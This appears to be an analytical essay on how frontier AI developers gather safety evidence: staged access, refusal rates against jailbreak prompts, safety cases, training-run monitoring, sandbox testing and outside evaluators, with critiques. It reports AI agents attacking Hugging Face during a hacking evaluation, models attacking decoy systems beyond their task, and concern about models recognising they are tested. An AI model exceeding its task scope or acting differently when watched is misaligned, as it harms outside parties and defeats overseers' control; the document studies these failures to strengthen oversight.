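A developer can also let a few people use the model first and treat what happens as another test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes doing this inside the company with a model trained for long-running tasks. Employees with limited access saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

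This is good evidence that limited use finds problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the fixed model was safe, because tests built from known failures mostly catch those failures again. By the rule of three, ten thousand uses without a serious problem are still consistent with a rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. A company's own employees are also unlikely to behave like attackers.

OpenAI limited who could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers got access first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives defenders wider access. Everyone else got a version with stronger refusals. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, about one in twelve such attempts would still succeed, so OpenAI also uses classifiers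 and account monitoring.

OpenAI also built a retest from its worst incident, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July while running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. The company took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The difference is large, but the test covers only one kind of temptation, and GPT-6.1 Astra's later trouble with staying in scope suggests that the improvement doesn't carry over reliably to the next model.

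OpenAI has formalised its release stages since July. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model starts in a sealed research environment, moves to employees and then to the public, and needs a safety review before each move. The first stage matters because a model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

### What a safety case is

Each practice gives a piece of evidence, and someone has to decide whether the combined evidence is sufficient. Companies in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. In an earlier set of sketches, Anthropic said a mathematical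 guarantee of safety was probably infeasible and suggested that the argument should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

A safety case can rest on one of three arguments: the model can't do the harm, safeguards would stop it, or the model wouldn't try. METR's template calls these inability, control and alignment. The upper bound above supports an inability argument. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, it could no longer argue inability for hacking and had to rely on control and alignment.

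METR's template applies the idea to scale. Before training a leading model further, the developer writes a "pre-scaleup safety case" based on test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour. The case states how far the developer can safely scale up without crossing a threshold it hasn't prepared for. An outside organisation must approve the case, and the developer may not train beyond the stated limit. The last column of the bound's table gives the kind of number such a case would need.

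OpenAI made its own proposal on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it is still working towards. Bu Shuqing, in the Chinese-language *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process:

1. The training team documents three areas: how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it.
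2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, a priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses training automatically. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

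The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this reaches a set level. Developers should also use checkpoints from the run to attack their own sandboxes and find the gaps. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

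The dissent report and the veto are the strongest parts of the proposal because they give someone other than the training team the power to stop a run. But Bu describes no requirement to forecast what the model will be able to do by the end of the run. A team could meet every requirement and still end up with a model far better at hacking than anyone expected, with a sandbox and monitors designed for a weaker one. METR's pre-scaleup case would fill that gap if someone could write a convincing one.

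### Cost, time pressure and the missing slope

All of these practices slow a developer down. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, and says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays". In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI complained that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't tell whether other laboratories met comparable standards. A company that adopts these practices alone gives its rivals an advantage, which is more an argument for common rules than against safety cases.

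Time pressure also affects how well people do the work. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time to work carefully (The News, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. The release schedule supports Robinson's argument, since OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The 20 business days of testing in the European Commission's code would have filled nearly all of that month.

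Outside assessors could ease the pressure because they have no launch date to meet. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements of 16 November that give four organisations access to checkpoints, source code and training data. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Mowshowitz objects that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

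Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would then fall back on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. He also compares relying on safety cases to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects.

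The cliff objection applies mainly to rules that only block deployment. A safety case required before each scale-up takes effect earlier, with a margin that depends on the slope. Westover's first objection is harder to answer, partly for reasons Long gives in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Safety engineers normally argue that a defined system is safe under specified conditions, usually those of its intended use. A general-purpose model has no such narrow conditions, and many of the worst risks come from deliberate misuse. The AI Security Institute also warns, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that rapid progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk.

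The weakest part of an inability argument is the slope, b. The back-tests described earlier covered only loss and ordinary benchmarks, so none of them validated a slope for a dangerous ability. Without a validated slope, a developer can defend 15 points per tenfold scale-up as easily as 60, and the table shows that the acceptable scale-up is 100-fold or only threefold, depending on this choice.

OpenAI's November proposal may help a little. It suggests perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds, and OpenAI has published how its own models' perplexity changed over time. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so the fourfold step in the previous section's example, which cut loss from 1.855 to 1.788, lowers perplexity from about 6.4 to 6.0. Loss is the quantity that can be predicted most accurately from small models,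 which makes it a good measure of how much a model has changed, but it is a poor measure of how much better the model has become at hacking, especially after heavy reinforcement learning.

The company could find out how poor its extrapolation is by testing it on Astra. It already has perplexity figures and hacking scores for a series of models, so it could fit a curve to every model before Astra and check whether the steepest plausible slope would have put Astra above the Critical threshold.
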